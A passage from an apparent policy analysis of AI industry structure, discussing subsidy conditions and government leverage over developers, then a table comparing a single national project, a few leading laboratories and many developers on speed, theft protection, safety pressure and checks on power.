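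Companies can decline the offer. The leading developers raise so much private money that they have little need for a subsidy, while a struggling newcomer might have to accept every condition. The policy could then burden the firms it was meant to help. Governments have more influence when they control something money can't easily buy, such as federal land, permits or export licences.

That influence is also dangerous, because officials who can add conditions at any time can use them to punish a critic, as Anthropic's experience suggests. As with safety standards, it would be safer for Congress to set the conditions in advance. This would take longer, and a later Congress could still remove them.

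### The three structures compared

Table entries marked "evidence" rest mainly on events or measurements, and those marked "argument" rest mainly on reasoning, models or invented numbers. The column for many developers assumes that a country uses these tools alongside its leading laboratories.

| Measure | One project | Three to five laboratories | Many developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A single gain of perhaps 7 to 12 months, minus delays and lost ideas (argument) | Fast so far, with frequent changes of leader (evidence) | Followers catch up cheaply but rarely lead (evidence); separating clouds from models could slow the leaders (argument) |
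| Protection from theft | Fewer targets but a bigger prize (argument) | More targets, which the government could help defend (argument) | Rivals can simply download open-weight models (evidence); a delay of about a year limits what they gain (argument) |
| Pressure to cut corners on safety | Less between American companies, perhaps more with China (argument) | Considerable, unless rules bind every laboratory (argument, with weak support from games) | Little change unless newcomers reach the frontier (argument) |
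| Checks on power | Weakest, since no rival could expose or replace it (argument) | A company can refuse and sue, but a customer can go elsewhere (evidence) | Users keep copies that nobody can switch off (evidence), and more outsiders can test companies' claims (argument) |
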